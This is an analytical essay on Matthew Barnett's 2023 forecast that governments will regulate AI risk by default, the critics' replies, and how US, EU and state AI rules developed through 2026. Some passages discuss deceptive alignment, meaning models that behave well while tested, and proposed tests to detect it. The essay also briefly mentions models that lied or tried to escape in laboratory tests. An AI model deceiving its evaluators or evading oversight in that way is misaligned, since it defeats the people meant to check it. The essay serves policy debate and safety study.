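# Matthew Barnett on how society will respond to AI risk

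## What Barnett argued in November 2023

Matthew Barnett is a researcher who writes about the economics and risks of artificial intelligence. In 2023 he worked at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. On 1 November that year he published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of catastrophic AI risk. This is the risk that advanced AI will kill a large part of humanity or take the future out of human control, either because people use it as a weapon or because it pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. The researchers, advocates and funders who work on such risks form the AI safety community. Many of them have ties to LessWrong or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

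Barnett thought that many people's scenarios of AI catastrophe in this community wrongly assumed that society would ignore the danger or do little about it until too late. He expected governments to adopt broad safety rules and tighten them as AI grew more capable. He thought this would happen "by default", meaning even without further effort from the people already organised around the problem.

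Barnett was confident that society would notice the risk from AI and act on it. He was also hopeful, though with many hedges, that this action would reduce the risk enough.

### The year before the essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Senators questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the same month, and he told them, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

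On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Barnett's essay appeared two days later, as the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park with representatives of 28 countries. Donald Trump has since rescinded the order, according to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term*.

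The federal response surprised people who followed the subject. Barnett quoted one of them, Aaron Bergman, who guessed that, as seen from 2018, a response this good had about a 1% chance. Stefan Schubert, a researcher who had written about this kind of misjudgement before, concluded that anyone so surprised had a seriously wrong model of how society behaves and should rethink whatever else they had based on it, which Barnett tries to do in his essay.

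### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

Barnett argued against what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Writers seldom state this assumption outright, but he found it stated in Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022), a speculative history of the years to 2050 and beyond. In Hobbhahn's 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and make it public. Unidentified people use it to design a lethal virus and release it at Dubai's airport, killing about 1,000 people. The virus dies out only because it kills its hosts faster than it can spread, and a slightly different one might have killed two billion. Parliaments pass no major law, and within a week the media have moved on to other stories. Stranger incidents follow, including one in which a chatbot seems to have recruited a cult to free it from its data centre, and the public forgets them as quickly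 as it forgot an oil spill in the 2010s.

Schubert found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills, so one spill does not make them fear a wave of others. They would be far more frightened by harm from a new and poorly understood technology that gets substantially more powerful every year. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. It is a good point, because a thousand deaths from an AI-designed virus would give the public reason to fear what AI could design the next year.

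The passages Barnett chose make society in Hobbhahn's scenario look a little less responsive than it is. Elsewhere in the scenario, the public demands regulation of AI companies much as it demanded regulation of banks after 2008. Governments pass laws in response, but these achieve almost nothing because AI is hard to define in a statute, regulators have close ties to the companies, and nobody wants to lose the tax revenue. Schubert's reply is a much weaker objection to this kind of failure, in which society notices the problem and acts inadequately, than to the week-long memory.

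Barnett thought the assumption made most sense in stories of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable in weeks or less. If a small team in a basement goes from nothing to world-beating AI in that time, society has nothing to react to beforehand. He read Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that there would be "no fire alarm" for such AI as part of the same picture. By 2023 AI was a large and very public industry, and Barnett judged the basement version, taken literally, very unlikely.

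### From a strong start to stricter rules

The central inference of the essay is short. Governments, scientists and the press had reacted strongly while AI was still nearly harmless and had barely touched the economy. A more capable AI, with visible effects on ordinary life, should therefore provoke a stronger reaction. Barnett expected regulations to become stricter and wider in scope as companies deployed more powerful systems, alongside growing popular fear of losing control of the technology. He noted too that the burst of activity had followed impressive new language models, which suggested to him that the models had set it off and not some special push by effective altruists. (Several readers thought he was giving the AI safety community far too little credit.)

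This is an extrapolation from about one year. It works if public concern tracks what AI can do. If concern had instead tracked novelty, 2023 would have looked just the same, and the following years would have looked quite different. Barnett had three reasons for expecting the trend to hold:

1. People think ahead, and often, though not always, take the advice of well-informed experts.
2. AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, which leaves time to get to know the risks of particular models, demonstrate how they fail and study the failures.
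3. Safety, including the problem of AI killing everyone, is a natural thing for people to care about.

The argument depends mostly on gradual growth, because foresight, expert advice and a wish to stay alive are of little use to a government that has weeks to act. In a comment the day after publication, Barnett added a simpler reason, a general prior that governments regulate any scary new technology. He did not expect them always to do it thoughtfully.

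### The forecast about deception

To make the argument testable, Barnett picked a hard case. He had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies Habryka still didn't expect to see, and Habryka named "any kind of eval system that's robust to deceptive alignment". An eval is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Deceptive alignment means that an AI behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals, so passing a test proves little.

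Barnett doubted that policymakers would fail to worry about deception or that superficial tests would reassure them too easily, either of which could cause society to fail here. Within a week Sammy Martin, another forum writer, commented that Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned evaluations for abilities such as deceiving human operators, even though no one had yet observed a real case of deceptive alignment. Martin thought this refuted the idea that policymakers would not worry, and came close to refuting the idea that weak tests would satisfy them. The first conclusion is fair, but the second goes too far, because a plan to build tests is little evidence that officials will notice when a test is bad.

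Barnett put the probability at 60 to 90% that the United States would adopt, before 2035, AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. On the condition that transformative AI arrives before 2035 (roughly, AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution), his range was 75 to 94%. He gave examples of what such a rule might require:

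- rigorous tests of the model inside a simulation;
- getting the model "drunk", which means altering its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and then questioning it under many different conditions;
- a separate "lie detector" model that judges its answers;
- state-of-the-art mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to expose hidden motives;
- many slightly different copies of the model, in the hope that one of them is honest and can demonstrate the deception of the others.

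These were illustrations and not a checklist, and he spelled out the conditions further in a question on Manifold, a prediction market.

The forecast covers only the adoption of sensible tests, and Barnett said he was not calling any of the methods foolproof. A law could fully satisfy the forecast even if a deceptive model passed every test in it. One reader bet on "yes" and still expected deceptive alignment to be mostly unsolved in 2035. The same reader objected that the question was about what will happen, while the essay's claim was about what would happen without the AI safety community. Barnett answered that there was little value in forecasting a world where the community stays idle, since it almost certainly won't. His answer is reasonable, but even a clear "yes" on the question, which has eight years left to run, would not test the "by default" part of his thesis.

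### What he did not claim

Asked whether his optimism was premature, Barnett replied that his claim was about the trajectory of society's response, meaning how well society will respond at any given time considering the evidence and the level of AI capabilities then. He was not calling the policies of 2023 sufficient. Governments had written the existing rules for a technology with almost no impact on the world, and he expected the rules to change as the technology changed.

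He also accepted that aggressive action by the world might hardly change the probability of human extinction. The rules might be badly designed, or alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, might be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough. If alignment were that hard, he thought an indefinite worldwide pause would be the sane response, but he saw no strong evidence that it was. If deception turned out to be extremely hard to catch, he expected researchers to demonstrate it with "model organisms", models they deliberately train to misbehave to study the misbehaviour, and regulators to adjust.

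Barnett warned that legislators easily get things wrong when they do not fully understand a technology. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. One provision made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted material, even when the copying itself infringed nobody's rights. Critics say the provision has discouraged cryptography research around the world, which may have left computer systems less secure while having only a minor effect on piracy.

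There were some problems that Barnett did not expect anyone to solve by default. When a reader complained that he had named none, he added to the essay the example of long-term value drift, in which the values of AI systems move away from human ones over time. He was also sympathetic to Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition among AIs would work like natural selection and favour selfish ones. He generally suspected that the hard parts of AI risk would be things people have barely thought about, because society will not rush to fix a problem that is hard to see.

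### His advice

Barnett argued that if strong regulation is coming anyway, effort spent on making it happen is largely wasted, so effective altruists should work on making it good. He urged them to focus on well-targeted, expert-guided rules and to be wary of broad public advocacy. He wanted policies to start modest and become stricter or looser as the evidence changed. He singled out for criticism an earlier post that had proposed slowing AI down with stupid regulations, and in the comments he made the same criticism of some proposals for a pause, especially those with no way to adjust to new evidence.

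Barnett then conceded that his disagreement with the pause proposals often came down to how difficult alignment is, more than to any belief about how society would respond. His advice therefore needs two premises, one about society's response and one about the difficulty of alignment, and he argued at length only for the first. Someone could accept everything he said about governments and still consistently campaign for a pause because they believe alignment is extremely hard.

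### Do the hope and the worry fit together?

Barnett expected sensible regulations, roughly the kind that mainstream LessWrong safety researchers would write if they were in charge. He also said he worried most about hasty regulations based on inaccurate models of the risk, which conflicts with that expectation if both statements are read in their strongest form.

These views can be reconciled, because a single law can contain both good and bad provisions. Congress might require excellent tests for deception and also restrict harmless research for no benefit. Barnett could be confident about the tests and still have the fear he stated, that rules would reduce some aspects of AI risk a little "at great costs to the world in other respects".

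The weaker defence is that the bad rules might come first and the corrections later. Barnett's own example undermines it. The ban on bypassing digital locks was still in force in 2023, 25 years after Congress passed it, although periodic exemptions had softened it. Informed critics had complained about the ban the whole time, so it is poor evidence that regulators adapt as they learn.

Another difficulty is that Barnett relied on officials taking good advice, and in 2023 a large share of the people who understood deceptive alignment belonged to the AI safety community. If Congress writes good rules on deception because those people explain the problem to it, the rules did not come about by default. Barnett could answer that he was taking the community's research and quiet advice for granted and questioning only its public campaigns. That is probably the best reading of him, and it fits what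 he said in the comments about supporting people who work on well-targeted policy. But it narrows his thesis from a claim that society will handle the problem by itself to a claim that one kind of activism adds little.

The two statements are consistent if the hope applies to a few prominent dangers, such as deception, and the worry applies to the rest of legislation. The broader remark about putting safety researchers in charge is hard to reconcile with the copyright story.

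### Where the idea came from

Schubert had already named the underlying error in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Sleepwalk bias is the tendency to underrate how strongly people will act to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples included Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse, and the Y2K computer bug. He suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to break it. The other is that people confuse predictions ("this will happen") with warnings ("this will happen unless we act"), which earns the speaker credit for urgency but makes the prediction less accurate.

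Schubert was more guarded than Barnett. He said society is more likely to actually sleepwalk into a catastrophe if it arrives too fast, if the relevant people cannot easily observe it, or if voters do not find it pressing enough. He said the same of cases where conflicts and free-riding block cooperation, or where the problem is technically harder than it first seemed. He gave human-level AI as a possible example of a catastrophe that is hard to observe. He also warned against relaxing because of his argument, since an optimistic prediction can defeat itself just as a pessimistic one can. Barnett denied being complacent, but he used the argument to recommend moving effort elsewhere.

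In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), Sammy Martin reviewed predictions about the pandemic from February and March of that year and found that many forecasters, himself included, had underestimated how strongly countries would eventually react. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Lockdowns across Europe reduced the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, to between 0.6 and 0.8. Martin called the pattern the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after Terry Pratchett's joke Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". Schubert commented under the post that he had already called this sleepwalk bias, and cited the social theorist Jon Elster on our habit of treating other people as younger siblings, who deliberate less than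 we do. Martin replied that sleepwalk bias looked like the mirror image of his own effect, and that they seemed to have identified the same phenomenon independently.

Martin's evidence supports only half of Barnett's case. The reactions were strong, but they came late, and advance planning was as poor as the pessimists had expected. Martin attributed the rescue to a short-term aversion to danger, whereas Barnett's first reason is that people think ahead. When Martin imagined the same pattern in a slow AI takeoff, he described years of official reassurance and small disasters that nobody learns from, followed by a sudden panic and bans on AI development just before the crisis, or possibly just after it was too late.

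### What Barnett has written since

In April 2024 Barnett summarised his views on AI risk in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running thread he had opened in 2020. He still expected a strong response, as the heading "The default social response to AI will likely be strong" shows, but his worry had shifted from careless rules in November to excessive ones. He thought the base rate of overregulation across technologies was high, and said he found it difficult to name one technology that was clearly underregulated. He argued that more advocacy would push AI policy further past the best level. He called this a personal bias, and offered no count of cases to support the base rate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that synthetic biology, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and AI itself were underregulated. Barnett asked him why he thought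 the biological research needed stricter rules.

In the same summary, Barnett explained the premise that the essay had left mostly undefended. He thought alignment would probably be "somewhat easy", largely because GPT-4 already seemed to him more ethical and law-abiding than many humans, and he doubted that any single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He concluded that speeding AI up was plausibly a lot better than delaying it. His position in the 2023 essay was milder, and he asked mainly for better rules, but readers who already know his later position tend to see the essay as a case against regulation.

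Barnett later acted on this view by cofounding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work with AI, in 2025. A well-known effective altruist called him a "sellout and traitor" for doing so. Barnett replied in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he still considered himself an effective altruist, and that support for slowing AI had become a "sacred" value in a movement that ought to treat it as an open question. The company gives him a commercial interest in fast AI progress, which he did not have when he predicted that governments would step in.

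## Why critics expected neglect, failure or a late response

Many of the commenters who argued with Barnett agreed that governments had done more in 2023 than they had expected, but disagreed about how much that proved. Some doubted that the reaction would last or lead to much, and others thought it could last for years and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Much of this pessimism goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on AI alignment long before most people had heard of the subject.

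### No event will make everyone agree

Yudkowsky (2013), in *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you*, objected to a common kind of forecast, in which some event W happens, everyone sees that X is true, and they all support the forecaster's preferred policy Z. One of his targets was Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who expected that greatly extending the life of an old mouse would make the public demand a huge programme to rejuvenate people. Yudkowsky instead expected a week of news coverage and some worried bioethicists. For AI, he predicted that most people would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess. The same tiny group as before would worry about safety, and politicians would use event W to argue for whatever they already wanted.

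Some readers answered with counterexamples such as Sputnik and the Wright brothers' first flight, after which people quickly changed their minds. One commenter thought that AI researchers and other elites would very probably see human-level AI coming and try in good faith to limit the harm, a view close to the one Barnett argued for ten years later. Another participant replied that expecting AI to matter economically is very different from expecting a sudden jump to superintelligence, let alone choosing the right policies for one.

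The better-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke fill a room where three students were answering a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people try to look calm to avoid seeming foolish, and then mistake each other's calm for evidence. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

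Yudkowsky predicted that there would be signs of approaching AGI but no clear alarm. Experts would dispute every sign, he argued, partly because they judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. In 1901, for example, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was very far away, but only two answered. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his closing warning that, even in the best case, people who wait for certainty will act too late to help much.

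The events of 2023 are strong evidence against the 2013 forecast. Officials understood that ChatGPT was different from a chess computer, and the people who worried publicly about extinction now included the heads of the leading AI companies. In 2017 Yudkowsky had also guessed that any general panic would start with a Hollywood film and focus on relatively trivial dangers, and this was wrong too. The extinction statement of May 2023 worked a little like a fire alarm in his sense, because it made worrying about extinction respectable without presenting new evidence.

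The fire-alarm argument is stronger than Barnett's reading of it suggests. He took it as part of a view that AI would have no large visible effects until it took over. But Yudkowsky explicitly allowed for visible signs, and denied only that they would produce agreement that AGI was near and that it was time to act. There was no such agreement in 2023. Barnett's better answer is that governments can legislate without such agreement, as they have done on climate change while people still argued about the science.

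So Yudkowsky was mostly wrong about attention but may be right about action, especially drastic action. A reporting rule needs much less agreement than a worldwide halt. *On the UK Summit* concluded that there had been "a lot of talk relative to the amount of action" at Bletchley, but that the summit was well worth having.

### Governments fail even after clear warnings

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares, who posts as So8res, used COVID-19 to test what governments learn from a disaster. A warning shot is a visible incident that shows a larger danger without being the catastrophe itself. In early 2021 he had told effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research should be easy to win because the pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, public money paid for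 much of the research, and, by his account, only a handful of scientists really wanted it done. By contrast, AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is much more abstract.

By October 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He considered the reply that sensible advisers would be more senior by the time AI became dangerous, but he wanted a reason to expect them to have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

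Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, offered the main counterargument in the comments under Soares's post. He argued that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another, even if the first is objectively harder, so COVID-19 is a single example and not overwhelming evidence. He thought this left perhaps a 10% chance of sane government behaviour on AGI. Another reader, Kaj Sotala, recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", such as chemical weapons and human cloning. This suggests that AI would be hard to ban, because a great many people want it.

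Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging precedent. Mau, a commenter, pointed out that they have spread very slowly even though many countries had strong reasons to want them. Another commenter, LawrenceC, replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could put pressure on smaller countries, and that AI research is hugely profitable while nuclear weapons are expensive to maintain.

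People also disagreed about whether COVID-19 had been a warning shot at all. Fabian Schimpf noted that in the official account the virus jumped from animals, so officials saw no reason to restrict laboratories. Rob Bensinger answered that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which protects people from natural viruses too. Oliver Habryka expected people to make similar excuses after an AI incident, blaming one company's evil chief executive and learning nothing about AI in general.

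Sammy Martin had used the same pandemic to show how strongly people react to danger. The two arguments are compatible, because Martin was writing about lockdowns, which limited a harm already under way, and Soares was writing about preventing the next one. Soares's argument fits AI better if the first real catastrophe might also be the last. But Mau was right that failing at one easy task is far too weak as evidence to show that policy cannot deliver. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, added that their main hopes had never been in governments. They thought a warning shot could help by changing how AI companies behave.

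A year later Harrison Durland, commenting on Barnett's essay, named Soares as someone who ought to become less pessimistic after the events of 2023. Durland still feared that governments would delay their action, weaken it or divert it to lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. Barnett's essay has no list of past cases showing how often political talk of this kind leads to real action, and Durland reasonably asked for one.

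Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conceded that the United States now seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, which weakens the old example slightly, but they saw almost no international coordination. They now also argue that warnings about AI will probably be unclear, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. In their view, a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and learn from, so any disaster that serves as a warning will come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then treat the disaster as a reason to build better AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, the companies might say that the world urgently needs better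 AI to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to models that had lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests as "a collective shrug". Barnett had expected demonstrations like these to persuade regulators.

Yudkowsky and Soares did not rule out a harsh reaction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if they had prepared beforehand. This is a better argument against Barnett's advice than against his forecast. If a crisis empowers whoever has a plan ready, campaigning for a particular plan is worthwhile even when some regulation is coming anyway. The invasion of Iraq is also a good example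 of what Barnett feared, a forceful response aimed at the wrong target.

### Who deserves the credit for 2023

Several readers accepted that governments had acted but denied that they had acted by default. One LessWrong commenter said that the AI safety community had put a huge amount of effort into these policies and should do more of what was working. Commenting on Barnett's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, SiebeRozendal argued that the community's groundwork had let prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton read the arguments and speak openly about them. Ulrik Horn cited a think tank ranking that placed two of the community's institutes above Chatham House on AI. He had not looked closely at how the ranking was made, and Rozendal advised against relying on it.

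The timing that Barnett pointed to is fairly good evidence that the new language models were necessary for this response, since the community had been making its case for well over a decade without getting one like it. But the timing does not show that the models were enough. ChatGPT could have made ministers want advice about AI, while the community's earlier work determined what advice they received. Two of the developments that Barnett listed as signs of society waking up, the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, also came from organisations devoted to these risks.

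Another commenter proposed China as a test, because concern about AI catastrophe had less influence there. By the end of 2022, China had adopted rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In 2023 it added rules on generative AI and a draft standard for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before most politicians had heard of extinction risk from AI. The commenter thought that concern about catastrophe had clearly shaped key parts of Biden's executive order. Without it, the order would probably have looked more like the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with issues such as discrimination and privacy. Barnett agreed with the commenter's conclusion that there was plenty of appetite for AI regulation without any concern about extinction, and that the important thing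 was to make it effective.

These examples strongly support the claim that governments regulate AI by default, but give much less support to the claim that they regulate *catastrophic risk* from AI by default. Neither the Chinese red-teaming standard nor the early drafts of the European law focused on catastrophe. There is a little evidence on the other side, as a commenter quoted Chinese white papers from 2018 and 2019, one of which included a concern about self-improving algorithms.

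Nobody can observe how governments would have responded to AI in 2023 without the AI safety community, and no other country is a good comparison. China has a very different political system, and its experts can read Western research on testing models. The community may also have helped create the technology that caused the alarm. One LessWrong commenter held it responsible for the existence of OpenAI and Anthropic, and for developing the technique of training models on human feedback that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. If that is even partly right, then without the community there might have been no ChatGPT in 2022 for governments to react to, and "what would have happened anyway" has no clear meaning.

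Credit for speeding up the response is easier to defend than credit for all of it. A commenter argued that even if the same rules would have arrived eventually, getting them earlier leaves more time to correct them. Barnett replied to this group of critics that reconsidering which problems most need effort is not complacency.

### If alignment is very hard

Other critics thought the quality of the government response hardly mattered unless it led to a halt. One LessWrong commenter found the events of 2023 only slightly encouraging, mainly because they made it a bit more likely that governments would eventually stop AI development entirely. The commenter said that AI developers, unlike engineers on most other high-risk projects, don't understand how their systems work and can't predict what they will do, and that until they can, "little short of a Stop" would be much comfort. Greg Colbourn,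 commenting on Barnett's essay, was alarmed that a moratorium had not been under discussion at Bletchley. He complained that people accept around a 10% risk of catastrophe from AGI, at least a thousand times the risk they accept from nuclear power.

Someone who makes this objection can accept every prediction in Barnett's essay and still expect to die, because the objection is only about whether the response will be adequate. It also affects which government mistakes are worth worrying about, as a commenter called JWS explained in the same thread. If AGI is close and alignment is very hard, a clumsy law does little harm compared with the disaster it fails to prevent, but if there is more time and alignment is fairly easy, the law may be the bigger danger. Barnett's preference for careful rules over early, drastic ones makes sense in the second case but very little in the first, which fits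 his concession about the pause proposals.

Barnett later argued that alignment would be easier than his critics feared, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. People should therefore be able to tell whether an AI slightly smarter than themselves is taking bad actions, and adjust its training accordingly. They could then use that AI to help align a smarter one, and so on. The weak step is the judging, because a deceptive AI would take good actions for as long as it thought someone was checking.

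Good news about one part of the problem may also be weak evidence about the rest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher reports lowering the estimated chance that training a model purely to predict would produce an agent with goals of its own from 5–10% to 1–5%. But the researcher had never thought that this risk accounted for most of the difficulty.

### Takeoff may outrun lawmaking

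Barnett's dismissal of the basement scenario started a long argument on LessWrong. One commenter thought takeoff would most likely last months, with weeks the next most likely, and called this a mild win for Yudkowsky. Another reader answered that Barnett had rejected the scenario only "as it was literally portrayed", with a few people working in secret. Someone else objected that the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement", which Yudkowsky used in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, was about whether one or two insights could quickly make a single machine superhuman, not about who would build it. One reply was that Hanson had stressed the large stock of knowledge and routines that a mind needs, and that events had since supported his view better than the alternative.

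The first commenter conceded that Yudkowsky was wrong if he had predicted that hobbyists would build advanced AI, but did not give up the idea of a fast takeoff. The speed of takeoff is what matters for regulation, since a fast takeoff could also happen at a famous company with thousands of employees. Another commenter thought one might begin once AI could do all the work of improving AI without human help. By then, governments might have passed many rules and still be unable to keep up.

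The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force. If takeoff lasts only months, governments will have little more than the rules and emergency powers that exist when it starts. Barnett said it mattered more whether policies could adapt to new evidence about AI and the difficulty of alignment than whether the current rules were strict enough. That is true if takeoff lasts for years. In a shorter takeoff, governments that start with modest rules and plan to tighten them later might never have time to do so, even if society has noticed the danger and begun to act.

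### Industry may capture its regulators

One LessWrong commenter expected regulatory capture, in which AI companies, like other profitable industries, would gain so much influence over their regulators that the rules would barely restrain them. The commenter's examples included oil, pharmaceuticals, tobacco and asbestos. Regulation took decades to restrain the last two, although their harm was much easier to understand than anything about AI. Another commenter feared that Biden's order would serve as cover for speeding AI up, while safety researchers moved into impressive government jobs with little power. Both doubted that laws would do much, though neither denied that they would pass. Hobbhahn's scenario includes a similar problem, with regulators who are too close to the companies.

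Barnett tended to expect the opposite failure. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he quoted an old joke about governments in a crisis: "We must do something; this is something; therefore, we must do this." He also quoted Yudkowsky's earlier complaint that overcautious regulation causes many deaths that nobody notices. The same law can fail in both ways, because large companies sometimes welcome expensive rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford.

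An earlier LessWrong discussion about slowing AI compared genetically modified crops with fossil fuels, which helps to explain when industry wins. Governments held back the crops even though public opposition was fairly weak, because the crops were new and restricting them did little immediate harm. Fossil fuels are much harder to restrict because the whole economy already runs on them. AI in 2023 was more like the crops, but it becomes more like the fuels as more businesses depend on it. This is a serious problem for Barnett's central inference, because more capable AI gives the public more reason to demand strict rules but also gives more companies and workers a reason to fight them.

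### The necessary tests may not exist

Rules can also fail without any lobbying if they require something nobody knows how to do. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing of AI are feasible, both technically and for the institutions that would run them. They warned that computer scientists propose technical solutions "that may be infeasible or illegal".

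A LessWrong commenter objected to Barnett's forecast about deception, doubting that researchers had the tools to catch the most dangerous kinds. Without much better interpretability, the commenter thought, even the easy cases would need very burdensome tests. The commenter added that people use "deception" to mean several different things, each of which may need its own test, and that models deliberately trained to deceive might not reveal all of these early enough for regulators to respond. Another reader was puzzled that Barnett had chosen deceptive alignment as a problem that society might solve by default, since it could be one of the hardest parts of making very powerful AI safe.

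Barnett asked in the essay whether tests needed to catch all deception or only the most dangerous forms most of the time. The lower standard is reasonable for most products, but it is less comforting for AI because the most dangerous models are likely to be the best at recognising a test and behaving well during it. A weak test could then do harm by giving officials a reason to approve a model they would otherwise have worried about.

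Laws sometimes lead to the development of the technology needed to comply with them. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut some exhaust emissions by 90%, which no manufacturer then knew how to do at a reasonable cost. Within about five years, most new American cars had catalytic converters. A law that required reliable tests for deception might encourage research in the same way. But inspectors could tell whether a converter worked by measuring the exhaust, and nobody has a comparably reliable way to measure an AI model's hidden goals unless researchers put them there themselves.

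## Did regulation tighten as AI grew more capable?

When a commenter offered forecasts about public opinion on AI, Barnett replied that he would rather predict "regulatory stringency, quality, and scope". These are good measures for testing his central prediction, that rules get stricter and broader as AI gets more capable. AI became far more capable between November 2023 and December 2026, and the European Union tightened its rules for the most capable models over the same period. In the United States, the federal government dropped its main safety requirement for AI developers, two large states passed milder laws than their legislators had first wanted, and Congress debated bills that it did not pass.

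Much of the news about AI regulation concerns voluntary schemes and bills, so it helps to separate these from binding law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rules for the largest models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
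| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary, finalised in August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Proposed, draft released in June 2026 |
| Senate bill with a power to block models | Proposed, no text published by mid-September 2026 |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligent AI | Proposed |

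### A federal rule that lasted fifteen months

Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. According to the Star Tribune's *How much regulation of AI is too much?*, the order considered a wider range of risks than even the Europeans had, from everyday fraud to weapons of mass destruction.

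The order was broad but not strict. A company could report that its model had failed a safety test and release it anyway.

The order was also easy to undo. Republicans called it "dangerous" in their 2024 platform and said it held back innovation, and Fortune (2024) reported that experts considered its repeal the most obvious AI move to expect from Trump. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. Some of the order's influence lasted because federal agencies had already turned parts of it into guidance for their sectors. The Stimson Center expected Trump to restore some of the rest.

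The end of the requirement is the clearest evidence that regulation did not tighten steadily. It ended after the country elected a president from the other party, while models were improving quickly and nothing had happened to make them look safer. None of Barnett's three reasons for expecting the trend to hold (foresight, gradual progress and a natural concern for safety) accounts for elections.

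### California and New York

In the month of the revocation, Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway (2025) predicted in *US Federal Regulation of AI Is Likely To Be Lighter* that Congress would pass no general AI law and that states would fill the gap. Their forecast has been largely accurate so far.

California's legislature had already passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and pay for yearly outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could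 give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is mostly about transparency. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, a small sum for the few businesses the law covers. SB 53 does not require audits or ban the release of a dangerous model.

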